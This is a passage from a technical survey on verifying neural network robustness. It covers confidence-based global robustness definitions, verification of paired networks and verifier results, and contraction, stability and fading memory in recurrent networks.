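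The set of digital pictures is not connected either, because pixel values are multiples of 1/255. For ε below 1/255, each picture's only neighbour is itself, so the property holds trivially. The argument works again once ε is at least 1/255, since we can get from any picture to any other by changing pixels one level at a time.

A useful classifier must assign different classes to different inputs, so a robustness violation at a decision boundary is not in itself a defect. Researchers have therefore changed the definition of robustness over the whole input space.

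### Requiring confidence

Athavale and colleagues apply the requirement only where the network is confident. Let conf(x) be the softmax probability of the winning class and κ a threshold. Every pair in the domain must then satisfy:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

The line from p to q still crosses a change of class, but the definition allows this if both points there have low confidence.

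Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this definition too strict. Their symmetric version requires the classes to match only if conf(x′) > κ as well. Suppose a network recognises a dog with 95% confidence but, after a small change to the image, classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence. With κ = 0.8, this violates the 2024 definition but not the symmetric one. As with relaxed robustness, the argument for allowing this is that a person can handle the low-confidence answers.

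The two definitions require different distances between points that the network confidently assigns to different classes. Suppose the network confidently classifies one point of a box as a and another as b. Under the 2024 definition, every point within ε of the first has class a and every point within ε of the second has class b, so the two points must be more than 2ε apart. The symmetric definition requires only that they be more than ε apart.

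Athavale and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of a network with one input x and two raw scores, x and 0. The network changes class at x = 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 (about 1.1) from zero. With κ = 0.75, it satisfies the 2024 definition for ε up to about 1.1 and the symmetric definition for ε up to about 2.2.

Neither definition guarantees anything for inputs on which the network has low confidence. Like relaxed robustness, both hold trivially if the network's confidence never reaches the threshold. A high-confidence answer can also still be wrong, as with the misread speed-limit sign.

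For a network with two classes, a threshold κ near 0.5 excludes almost no inputs, because the winning class always scores above 0.5 except at exact ties. The boundary argument applies again, so only a network whose predicted class never changes along its continuous inputs can satisfy the property.

Another way to allow for decision boundaries is to add an output class that means "not robust here". In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) require any two close inputs to have the same class unless at least one of them gets the extra class. The drawback is that the network gives no usable answer in a strip between any two ordinary classes.

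Programs that certify answers as robust can be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier certifiers were unsound in some circumstances, in ways that could be exploited. One cause is that certifiers often use approximations that do not guarantee a safe bound. Tobler et al. wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct.

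### Bounding the output or the probability

Global standard robustness avoids the boundary problem by limiting how much the output can change. A continuous network's scores can change gradually as its prediction switches from class a to class b, so close inputs on either side of the boundary need not violate the limit.

Bounding the change in each output score by δ protects the class wherever the winning score leads by more than 2δ, because the margin rule for local robustness now applies at every input. This partly answers Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's objection that such a bound does not express the requirement that a classifier's answer stay the same. The main drawback is that a single δ has to cover the part of the domain where the output changes fastest, even if that part contains only noise.

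Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider global robustness too strong for settings without an attacker, and require it only with high probability. They draw two inputs x and x′ from a distribution D that represents the inputs the network will meet. For a Lipschitz constant L and a permitted failure rate p, the requirement is:

Pr(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p.

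To check this, Mangal and colleagues' algorithm first finds regions that contain every violating pair and possibly some harmless ones. It then estimates how likely a violation is by sampling only from those regions, since violations may be too rare for ordinary random testing to find. They were still implementing the algorithm and report no experiments.

This definition does not cover the worst case. If inputs to the spike network are drawn uniformly, only about 0.25% of the pairs within 0.001 of each other touch the spike. The network therefore satisfies the definition with p = 1%, although its output can jump from 0 to 1, and an attacker could choose exactly those inputs.

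The result also depends on D, which is usually unknown. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never within 8/255 of each other at every pixel, so unless D contains slightly altered copies of the same picture, the condition mostly concerns rare near-duplicates.

### Why the property needs two runs

A feedforward network corresponds to a set of runs, one for each input. We can check an ordinary property, such as "the confidence is always above κ", one run at a time. Local robustness is also an ordinary property, because f(x₀) is a fixed value that we can compute in advance and compare with the output of each run.

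Global robustness is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of the whole set of runs, and it cannot be expressed as a check on single runs. A run is an input x paired with an output y, and any such run occurs in some globally robust network, namely the one that outputs y everywhere. To admit all globally robust networks, a list of allowed runs would therefore have to include every run, so every network would pass, including the one with the spike.

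A violation of global robustness always consists of two runs, so researchers also call it a 2-safety property. This suggests a way to check it with existing tools. Put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one system:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

The paired system, or self-composition, is a larger network F that runs two copies of the original network f. A condition on two runs of f therefore becomes a condition on one run of F. For global robustness, the condition is that whenever the two halves of F's input are close, the two halves of its output are close too.

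The paired system has twice as many inputs and hidden units as a single network, but verifying it can be much more than twice as hard. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so 50 units have up to 2^50 combinations of states, and two copies have up to 2^100. The inputs also range over the whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood, so more units could be in either state.

### The construction of Boetius and Leue

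Ordinary verifiers expect a box of inputs and a simple condition on the output, but the set of close pairs is not a box. Boetius and Leue solve this by attaching two auxiliary networks to the paired system. For global standard robustness in the L∞ norm, with n inputs, the construction works as follows:

1. Take a point x in X and a shift τ with n components, each between −ε and ε. Together they form a box of 2n numbers.
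2. The first auxiliary network, net_In, turns them into the pair (x, x′). It computes x + τ and moves any component that has left the domain back to the nearest limit. This needs only minima and maxima, which a ReLU network can compute exactly because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).
3. Two copies of f compute y = f(x) and y′ = f(x′).
4. The second auxiliary network, net_Sat, computes δ minus the largest absolute difference between corresponding components of y and y′. The result is at least zero exactly when the outputs are close enough.
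5. A verifier checks whether this number is at least zero for every point in the box from step 1.

Boetius and Leue prove that the answer is yes exactly when f has the global property. Step 2 produces every close pair, since we can choose τ = x′ − x. It produces no other pairs, because moving a component back to the limit of the domain never takes it further from x. The auxiliary networks are not trained, so they add no approximation error.

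For the small feedforward network, let both inputs range from 0 to 2, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The point x = (0.5, 0.2) and the shift τ = (0.1, −0.1) give x′ = (0.6, 0.1). The outputs are 0.9 and 1.5, so net_Sat returns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the pair is a counterexample. With δ = 0.6, net_Sat returns 0 for this pair and at least 0 for every other pair, so the property holds.

Other properties need different auxiliary networks. For Lipschitz robustness, net_In passes on any two points of the domain and net_Sat computes L·‖x − x′‖ − ‖y − y′‖. net_Sat needs the inputs as well as the outputs because the permitted output change depends on the distance between the inputs.

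Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work. One practical difficulty is that a verifier may bound the two copies of the network separately and lose track of how their values are related. Athavale and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example with two identical copies of a small network that receive the same input. Their outputs must be equal, but separate bounds allow them to differ by up to 1. A verifier that tracks the difference from layer to layer computes it as exactly 0.

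### What verifiers have proved

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested their confidence-based definition on paired networks, using the verifier Marabou. They trained networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about credit risk, income, reoffending and law students. They approximated softmax with straight line segments to give Marabou linear conditions.

This approximation limits the number of classes the verifier can handle. With n classes, the computed confidence can be off by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small error from the segments. The first term is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the verifier has to prove the property at κ minus the total error. For ten classes, this lower threshold would always be below 0.5, where the soundness theorem no longer applies.

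The credit network, which was 71% accurate, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. A 45-second search for the lowest threshold at which it was robust gave 0.75. The proofs for the other three networks covered thresholds above 0.5 and took 50 seconds or less. Two of these networks have only two classes, so for thresholds close to 0.5 it is worth checking whether they ever give both answers.

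Athavale and colleagues write that the credit network is robust above a confidence of 0.75 for all input distances. Taken literally, this means that any input with confidence above 0.75 would share its class with every other input in the domain. Counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses two classes, so no input could have confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee would apply to no inputs. The tests covered input distances ε from 0.001 to 1, and whether a distance of 1 spans the whole domain depends on how the inputs were scaled.

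#### A dedicated verifier

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR specifically for global robustness. It measures confidence as the margin between the highest raw score and the second highest, and searches for the smallest margin at which no permitted change to the input can alter the predicted class. It tightens a lower and an upper bound on this margin until they meet or three hours have passed.

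They tested it on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, for changes from one given class to another. The table shows average results for two MNIST networks under L∞ changes. Leads are percentages of the largest lead the network can reach on any input. Marabou used the full three hours in each case.

| Network | ε | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds | Largest lead in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
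| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.05 | 57–58 | 3.9 min | 30–157 | 73 |
| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.1 | 80–81 | 0.4 min | 54–154 | 73 |
| 550 neurons, convolutional | 0.05 | 23–44 | 180 min | 3–181 | 30 |
| 550 neurons, convolutional | 0.1 | 49–59 | 166 min | 17–202 | 30 |

Marabou's upper bounds are above 100%, so they guarantee nothing for any input. VHAGaR's bounds are much tighter, but the last column shows that a precise bound is not always useful. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the smaller network requires a lead of about 80%, but the largest lead on any picture in the dataset is 73%, so on average the guarantee covers none of the pictures. At ε = 0.05, it covers only the pictures that the network classifies most confidently.

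Across all the kinds of change tested, including brightness and rotation, the gap between VHAGaR's bounds averaged 1.9, against 154.7 for Marabou. Sampling made the networks look much more robust than they were. Estimates of the required lead from 70,000 samples were 9.2 times lower than VHAGaR's lower bound when the samples came from the dataset, and 25.6 times lower when they were random.

#### Larger networks

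Athavale and colleagues (2026) present TwoSafe, which tracks the difference between the two copies. They ran it with a two-hour limit on four networks, which predict bar exam results (Law), classify particles at CERN (LHC), advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) and recognise human activities from sensor data (HAR).

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | κ | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
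| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

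The 2024 tool ran out of memory on every HAR task. TwoSafe may have succeeded there partly because the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The permitted changes are also small, since the HAR inputs range from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of that range.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only one part of the input space. TwoSafe found no input in that part that reached the required confidence, so the guarantees might not apply to any input. It found such inputs for the other three networks.

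Tools that bound the output instead of the class can handle larger networks. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GROCET, which computed global bounds for networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden neurons on a graphics processor. GROCET gives an upper limit on how far the output can move, so a large value may come from a loose calculation rather than a fragile network. Adding this limit to the training penalty for a CIFAR-10 network made the limit more than ten times smaller, but also reduced accuracy on test images.

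*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of output bound. When its tool, SABRE, cannot settle a problem, it splits the problem into cases according to which of the two copies has the larger value at a chosen hidden unit. Of 817 problems from aircraft advice and image classification, SABRE solved more than methods that split on each copy's units separately. It is still incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that holds.

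## Robustness of networks with memory

In a recurrent network, a change to one input can affect every later output, because the hidden state carries the change forward. In the running example, h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t with y_t = h_t and h_0 = 0, changing only the first input by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, even though the inputs from the second step onwards stay the same. If every input changes by 0.1, these effects add up, as in the table in the background section.

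Standard robustness extends to a network with memory if the condition covers whole sequences. Whenever the inputs of two runs differ by at most ε at every step, their outputs must differ by at most δ at every step. The global version applies this condition to every pair of runs, while the local version fixes one run as the reference.

### Distances between sequences

There are other ways to measure how close two sequences are. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give three distances:

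- The largest per-step difference compares sequences of equal length, one step at a time.
- The common-subsequence distance is 1 − ℓ/n, where n is the length of the longer sequence and ℓ is the length of the longest sequence that we can obtain from both by deleting elements.
- The alignment cost is the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other. Each insertion or deletion has a fixed cost, and replacing u with v costs ‖u − v‖.

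When the alignment with the smallest total uses only replacements, the edit distance is the sum of the per-step differences. The table compares the sequence (1, 0, 2, 0) with two others. The first adds 0.1 to every input. The second inserts a 0 at the start, which delays the inputs by one step, and drops the last input. Each insertion or deletion adds 0.5 to the total.

| Distance from (1, 0, 2, 0) | to (1.1, 0.1, 2.1, 0.1) | to (0, 1, 0, 2) |
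|---|---|---|
| Largest per-step difference | 0.1 | 2 |
| Sum of per-step differences | 0.4 | 6 |
| Common-subsequence distance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Alignment cost | 0.4 | 1 |

The delay is a very large change under the per-step distances but a small one under the common-subsequence distance. The slightly noisy sequence is at the maximum common-subsequence distance because none of its elements match exactly. The right choice depends on the disturbance, with per-step distances suiting sensor noise and alignment suiting a camera that drops or repeats frames.

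The same choice arises for the outputs. In the running example, the late inputs give the outputs 0, 1, 0.5, 2.25 instead of 1, 0.5, 2.25, 1.125. The largest per-step gap is 1.75, but most of the outputs are only one step late, and their alignment cost is 1, the same as for the inputs.

Over long runs, the sum also becomes much larger than the largest difference. A change of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps has a largest difference of 0.1 but a sum of 100. A fixed limit on the sum therefore allows less change per step as the sequence grows, which makes it a poor model of constant noise. The rest of this section uses the largest per-step difference.

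Dantsin and Wolpert define robustness as continuity, meaning that for every output tolerance ε > 0, there must be an input tolerance δ > 0 that keeps the output change within ε. Every network satisfies this definition under the common-subsequence distance, because a sequence of length n is at least 1/(n + 1) away from every other sequence, and any smaller δ permits no change to the input. A useful requirement needs fixed numbers, such as an output change of at most 0.2 when one input in a hundred is missing.

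### How the gap accumulates

Let e_t be the output gap after step t when every input in the perturbed run is larger by 0.1. Subtracting the reference run's update from the perturbed run's update cancels x_t and leaves

e_t = 0.5·e_(t−1) + 0.1, with e_0 = 0.

Repeating this step gives a geometric series:

e_t = 0.1·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5^(t−1)) = 0.2·(1 − 0.5^t).

The gap is 0.1, then 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on. It approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 but never reaches it, so it stays within δ = 0.2 at every step. Changes that vary in size or sign cannot produce a larger gap, because each contributes at most as much as it does here.

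The running example is therefore globally standard robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, for runs of any length. No smaller δ works. With δ = 0.19, for instance, the first four steps stay within the limit, but the fifth exceeds it at about 0.194.

If we replace the factor 0.5 with 1.1, the recursion becomes e_t = 1.1·e_(t−1) + 0.1, so e_t = 1.1^t − 1. The gap exceeds 0.2 at the second step, and reaches about 1.59 after ten steps and 116 after fifty.

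| Factor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.1998 | approaches 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | grows by 0.1 per step |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.331 | 0.611 | 1.594 | grows by about 10% per step |

For a fixed number of steps, even the network with factor 1.1 is continuous. Over ten steps, its output changes by at most about 15.9 times the largest input change. It is therefore robust under Dantsin and Wolpert's definition for sequences of fixed length. Unlike the running example, however, it has no single bound that holds for all lengths.

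### Networks with a hidden vector

A larger network has a vector as its hidden state:

h_t = σ(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t + b), with output y_t = C·h_t.

Suppose the activation function σ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. This is true of ReLU and of tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. If the inputs of two runs differ by at most ε at each step, then

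‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)‖ + ‖U‖·ε.

This is the earlier recursion with ‖W‖ in place of 0.5 and ‖U‖·ε in place of 0.1. If ‖W‖ < 1 and both runs start in the same state, the output gap at every step is at most

‖C‖·‖U‖·ε / (1 − ‖W‖).

With ‖W‖ = 0.9, ‖U‖ = ‖C‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1. Guaranteeing δ = 0.2 in this way would require ‖W‖ ≤ 0.5.

A network can satisfy such a bound even if ‖W‖ exceeds 1. Suppose W has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Then ‖W‖ > 1, because W maps (0, 1) to the longer vector (2, 0.5). But if we measure a state's size by the larger of |h₁| and 8·|h₂|, each step shrinks the gap between two runs with the same inputs to at most 0.75 of its previous size. The accumulated gap therefore stays bounded in this norm, and hence in the usual norms, with a larger constant.

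Differences die out in a linear network if the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, but checking this is not enough in general. Designers of echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and stay fixed during training, often scale the weights to bring the radius below 1. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a radius of 0.95 in one example.

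With ReLU, a network can meet this condition and still have runs that move apart. For example, if W has the rows (1.2, 1) and (−1, −1), its eigenvalues are about 0.56 and −0.36, so it meets the condition. Suppose a ReLU network with these weights starts at (1, 0) and receives only zeros as input. The second unit's sum is negative at every step, so ReLU sets it to zero. Without a negative value from the second unit to reduce it, the first unit grows by 20% at every step. A run that starts at (0, 0) stays there, so the distance between the two runs keeps growing.

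### Four kinds of forgetting

Control theorists and machine-learning researchers use several related properties to describe how a network's past loses its influence.

**Contraction** means that two runs given the same inputs move closer together at every step by at least a fixed factor. For a network with update h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t), there must be a number λ < 1 such that

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − h′‖ for all states h, h′ and every input x.

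Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call such networks stable.

**The echo state property** requires convergence but no particular speed. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) defines it to mean that the gap between runs from any two starting states tends to zero for every bounded input sequence. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) instead requires that inputs stretching infinitely far into the past uniquely determine the current state.

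**Incremental input-to-state stability** also covers runs with different inputs. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, define it by the inequality

‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h′_0‖, t) + γ(largest input difference so far).

The function β is zero when the starting states are equal and otherwise falls towards zero over time. The function γ is zero when the inputs are equal and increases with the difference between them. *A mathematical framework for time-delay reservoir computing analysis* (2026) interprets β as forgetting and γ as robustness to noise. When both runs start in the same state, their states differ by at most γ(ε) at every step. In the running example, we can take β(r, t) = 0.5^t·r and γ(r) = 2r, which gives the bound of 0.2 again.

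**Fading memory** adds that old input differences matter less than recent ones. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*, trace the standard definition to Boyd and Chua in 1985 and restate it for systems with a hidden state. They multiply each input difference by a weight w(k), where k is its age. The weight is at most 1 and falls to zero as k grows. Their definition uses continuous time, but the version for separate steps is

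‖y_t − y′_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h′_0‖, t) + γ(largest value of w(t − s)·‖x_s − x′_s‖ over all steps s ≤ t).

For the running example, w(k) = 0.75^k and γ(r) = 3r satisfy this inequality. Suppose two runs start in the same state, receive inputs that differ by 1 at a single step, and then receive identical inputs for ten steps. The incremental-stability bound is still 2, while the fading-memory bound has fallen to about 0.17. The actual gap is about 0.001.

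| Property | Forgets the starting state? | Bounds the effect of input changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | yes, by a fixed factor per step | only with a further condition on how F depends on the input |
| Echo state property | yes, at no particular speed | no |
| Incremental input-to-state stability | yes | yes, through the largest change so far |
| Fading memory, in Bainier and colleagues' form | yes, as far as the output shows | yes, with less weight on older changes |

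#### Which properties imply which

Contraction alone does not limit how much a change in input can change the state. The network h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + sign(x_t) is a contraction with λ = 0.5, but changing an input from −0.001 to 0.001 immediately changes the state by 2. If F also changes by at most κ times the change in its input, contraction implies incremental stability with γ(r) = κr/(1 − λ). It also implies the echo state property and fading memory, as *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) explains.

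When the output is the whole hidden state, fading memory implies incremental stability because the weights never exceed 1. Incremental stability implies the echo state property because γ is zero for runs with identical inputs. The echo state property does not imply incremental stability, and the network with the sign function is a counterexample.

Bainier and colleagues prove in continuous time that incremental stability implies fading memory if all inputs share a bound and the starting states lie in a closed, bounded set.

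*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* also states a converse, that if the echo state property holds uniformly over bounded inputs, the network is a contraction in some norm. The one-unit network h_t = tanh(h_(t−1) + x_t) is a counterexample. At each step, a gap of size e between two runs with the same inputs shrinks to at most 2·tanh(e/2), which is less than e, so the runs converge. But the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so no fixed factor below 1 bounds the ratio of the new gap to the old one for states near zero. The network is therefore not a contraction in any norm, because every norm on single numbers is a multiple of the absolute value.

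This network is also incrementally stable, but its robustness is poor. Its output settles near −0.50 when the input is −0.05 at every step and near 0.50 when the input is 0.05, so an input change of 0.1 produces an output gap of about 1. With inputs of −0.0005 and 0.0005, the eventual gap is about 0.23, or 228 times the input change. The gap goes to zero as the input change does, so a suitable γ exists, but no Lipschitz constant works for runs of every length. To establish a particular δ, we need to know γ itself.

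### Bounds for trained networks

*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2022) proves the bound κε·(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ) for the hidden-state gap of any contraction and uses it to guarantee a classifier's answers. In the experiment, a simulated robot sees part of a handwritten digit at each step. A large image network turns each view into a list of features, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) combines them. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. Liu and colleagues scaled down the LSTM's weights during training to keep it contractive.

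For one of the ten digit classes, they calculated that the answer would stay correct if the features changed by less than 0.0886 at every step. They then added the same constant to all features. The contractive network made no errors up to this limit and somewhat beyond it. An unconstrained network made its first errors below 0.0886 but was more accurate than the contractive network for changes of 0.2 or more.

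The calculated limit is too large, however, because Liu and colleagues assume that softmax over m classes multiplies distances by at most 1/√m, or about 0.32 for ten classes. The correct factor in the L2 norm is 0.5, which softmax approaches when two classes share almost all of the probability equally. Correcting this alone reduces the limit to about 0.056. The test also gives little evidence of how tight the bound is, because it changes the input in only one direction, by adding the same constant to every feature, and an attack could choose a worse direction.

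*Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (Amini, Liu and Motee, 2021) studies random noise instead of the worst case. Noise that is independent across steps partly cancels over time. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step gives an output gap with a standard deviation of about 0.115, compared with the worst-case limit of 0.2 for changes of up to 0.1 per step.

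Each network had 60 hidden ReLU units and was trained to read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time, over 28 steps. One network was trained normally, and another had its recurrent weights restricted to keep it contractive. Two others were trained with a penalty on the estimated effect of noise, one using a Lipschitz bound and the other a linear approximation of how noise spreads. The table shows the noise level at which each network reached a given error rate.

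| Training | 3% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | ‖W‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.961 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.959 |
| Penalty from the Lipschitz bound | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.033 |
| Penalty from the linear approximation | 0.81 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 2.959 |

The contractive network tolerated the least noise. Amini and colleagues point out that contraction restricts only W, whereas the effect of noise also depends on the input weights U. A contractive network with large input weights can still be fragile. The contractive network also made more errors than the others even without noise, which explains part of the difference in the 3% column.

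These results show how loose a bound based on ‖W‖ can be. After 28 steps, it limits the hidden-state gap to about 17·‖U‖·ε for the contractive network and about 2 × 10^16·‖U‖·ε for the ordinary one, yet the ordinary network handled noise better. The bound is calculated as if the gap always lay in the direction that W stretches most, and it leaves out any cancellation among differences in the hidden units. Random noise rarely comes close to this worst case. The experiment therefore does not show that the ordinary network would withstand a deliberate attack, and the bound gives no useful guarantee that it would.

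Bonassi and colleagues likewise describe the function γ calculated from a network's weights as conservative. They suggest estimating a smaller one from many simulated runs. This estimate is usually closer to typical behaviour, but it is no longer proven to hold.

### Does contraction cost long-term memory?

The main objection to contraction is that a network which forgets perturbations also forgets information. Miller and Hardt make this precise. If inputs have size at most B and the update changes by at most κ times the change in its input, then dropping everything older than k steps changes the hidden state by at most a given tolerance, provided that

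k ≥ log(κB / ((1 − λ)·tolerance)) / log(1/λ).

For the running example with inputs of size at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, eight steps are enough. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the number of steps to 917 and the worst-case output gap from 2ε to 100ε.

Smaller input weights can reduce this gap. The network h_t = 0.99·h_(t−1) + 0.01·x_t computes a running average, and its output gap never exceeds ε. It has a long memory for slow trends, but a single input contributes only a hundredth of its size.

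We can calculate the trade-off for any network of the form h_t = λ·h_(t−1) + κ·x_t with λ between 0 and 1 and κ > 0. Suppose a change of size D in one input must still move the output by more than δ after k steps, so κ·λ^k·D > δ. Robustness for runs of any length requires κε/(1 − λ) ≤ δ. Together, these conditions give

D > ε / (λ^k·(1 − λ)).

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = k/(k + 1). For k = 100, D must exceed about 273ε, so such a network can robustly remember only large events for a hundred steps.

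#### What the experiments show

Miller and Hardt trained single-layer networks on four tasks, first without restrictions and then with a constraint that kept them contractive. In the table, RNN means a plain recurrent network. Perplexity is the effective number of equally likely next words, and F1 measures both missed and false labels.

| Task and measure | RNN, free | RNN, contractive | LSTM, free | LSTM, contractive |
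|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries, F1 (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Contraction barely reduced the performance of the plain networks, but it removed about a third of the LSTM's lead over the unrestricted plain network in word prediction and all of that lead in character prediction. Miller and Hardt conclude that where the contractive and unrestricted versions of a network perform equally well, either the task does not need long-term memory or the unrestricted network does not have it.

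They offer two replies to the LSTM results. The first is that their conditions are only sufficient and may be stricter than necessary. For example, if the gate that preserves old information can reach 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into any unit of that gate must sum to less than 0.01. A looser condition might reduce performance less.

The other reply is that the unrestricted language models behave like contractions on real text. Miller and Hardt searched for pairs of hidden states whose gap shrank least on sequences from the data. The gap shrank over blocks of about 80 steps for the character model and about 100 for the word model. This suggests that the networks forget in practice, but it is weak evidence of robustness. A search can miss the worst pair, an attacker need not use typical text, and a gap that is smaller after 80 steps may have grown considerably in between.

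These networks were small, so the loss in accuracy may differ in larger ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with digits, the contractive LSTMs reached 94.0% to 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for the unrestricted one.

#### Memory that does not fade

Some tasks require a network to store one fact indefinitely, which a contraction cannot do. A network that is not a contraction can, and it may still be robust around many inputs. For example, the network h_t = tanh(3·h_(t−1) + x_t) with h_0 = 0 stores the sign of its first input when all later inputs are 0. If the first input is 1, the state rises to about 0.995 and stays there. If the first input is −1, the state settles at about −0.995.

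With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation of the first sequence changes the output by about 0.045 at step one, 0.012 at step two and less after that, so the network is locally robust around that sequence for δ = 0.2. It is not globally robust, because first inputs of −0.05 and 0.05 eventually lead to outputs almost 2 apart. As with classifiers, storing a permanent yes-or-no fact creates a boundary where a small change has a large effect. Requiring contraction rules out this kind of memory everywhere, including at inputs where it would be robust.

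#### Architectures that are stable by construction

A designer can also choose an architecture that is a contraction whatever training does. One example is an echo state network with a suitable fixed W, because training changes only the output layer. It cannot undo the forgetting, although large output weights can still magnify the gap. Singh and colleagues describe a version with a leaking rate α between 0 and 1:

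h_t = (1 − α)·h_(t−1) + α·σ(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t + b).

If σ is 1-Lipschitz and ‖W‖ < 1, the contraction factor is at most 1 − α·(1 − ‖W‖), and each new input enters with weight at most α·‖U‖. The bound on the hidden-state gap is ‖U‖·ε/(1 − ‖W‖), because α cancels. With ‖W‖ = 0.5, ‖U‖ = 1 and α = 0.1, the guaranteed factor is 0.95 per step, compared with 0.5 for α = 1, but the gap for ε = 0.1 still never exceeds 0.2. The drawback, as with the running average, is that each input enters at only a tenth of the strength it has when α = 1.

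In a linear state-space layer, each hidden number follows h_t = λ·h_(t−1) plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and nonlinear layers process the result. Writing λ as e^(−e^a) and training the parameter a keeps λ between 0 and 1, which ensures that the layer forgets past inputs. But λ may still come arbitrarily close to 1, so a useful robustness bound also needs a fixed limit below 1 on λ and limits on the input and output weights.

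Bainier and colleagues' approximation theorem suggests that this design is less restrictive than it looks. For any incrementally stable system whose inputs are bounded and do not change too quickly, a stable linear recurrence followed by a memoryless nonlinear function can match the system's output to any accuracy, for all time. The theorem applies to continuous time and gives no bound on how many state variables the linear part needs. It also does not cover tasks that require permanent memory, because systems that perform them are not incrementally stable.

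In selective state-space models, the factor λ depends on the current input. The network is still a contraction if every λ(x) stays below a common limit under 1. But for h_t = λ(x_t)·h_(t−1) + x_t, an input change also alters how much of the old state survives, which adds

(λ(x_t) − λ(x′_t))·h′_(t−1)

to the gap. A robustness bound then needs a limit on the size of the state as well. LSTMs raise the same problem, and Miller and Hardt solve it by proving that no component of the LSTM's memory exceeds 1/(1 − f), where f < 1 is the largest value that the gate preserving old information can take.

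Whether to require stability also depends on what the network models. Bonassi and colleagues, who use recurrent networks to predict how industrial equipment responds to control signals, recommend enforcing stability only if the equipment is stable. If the equipment has an unstable equilibrium, small differences in its inputs lead to large differences later, and a network trained to damp them may be a poor model.

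## Whether diverse hidden representations dampen perturbations

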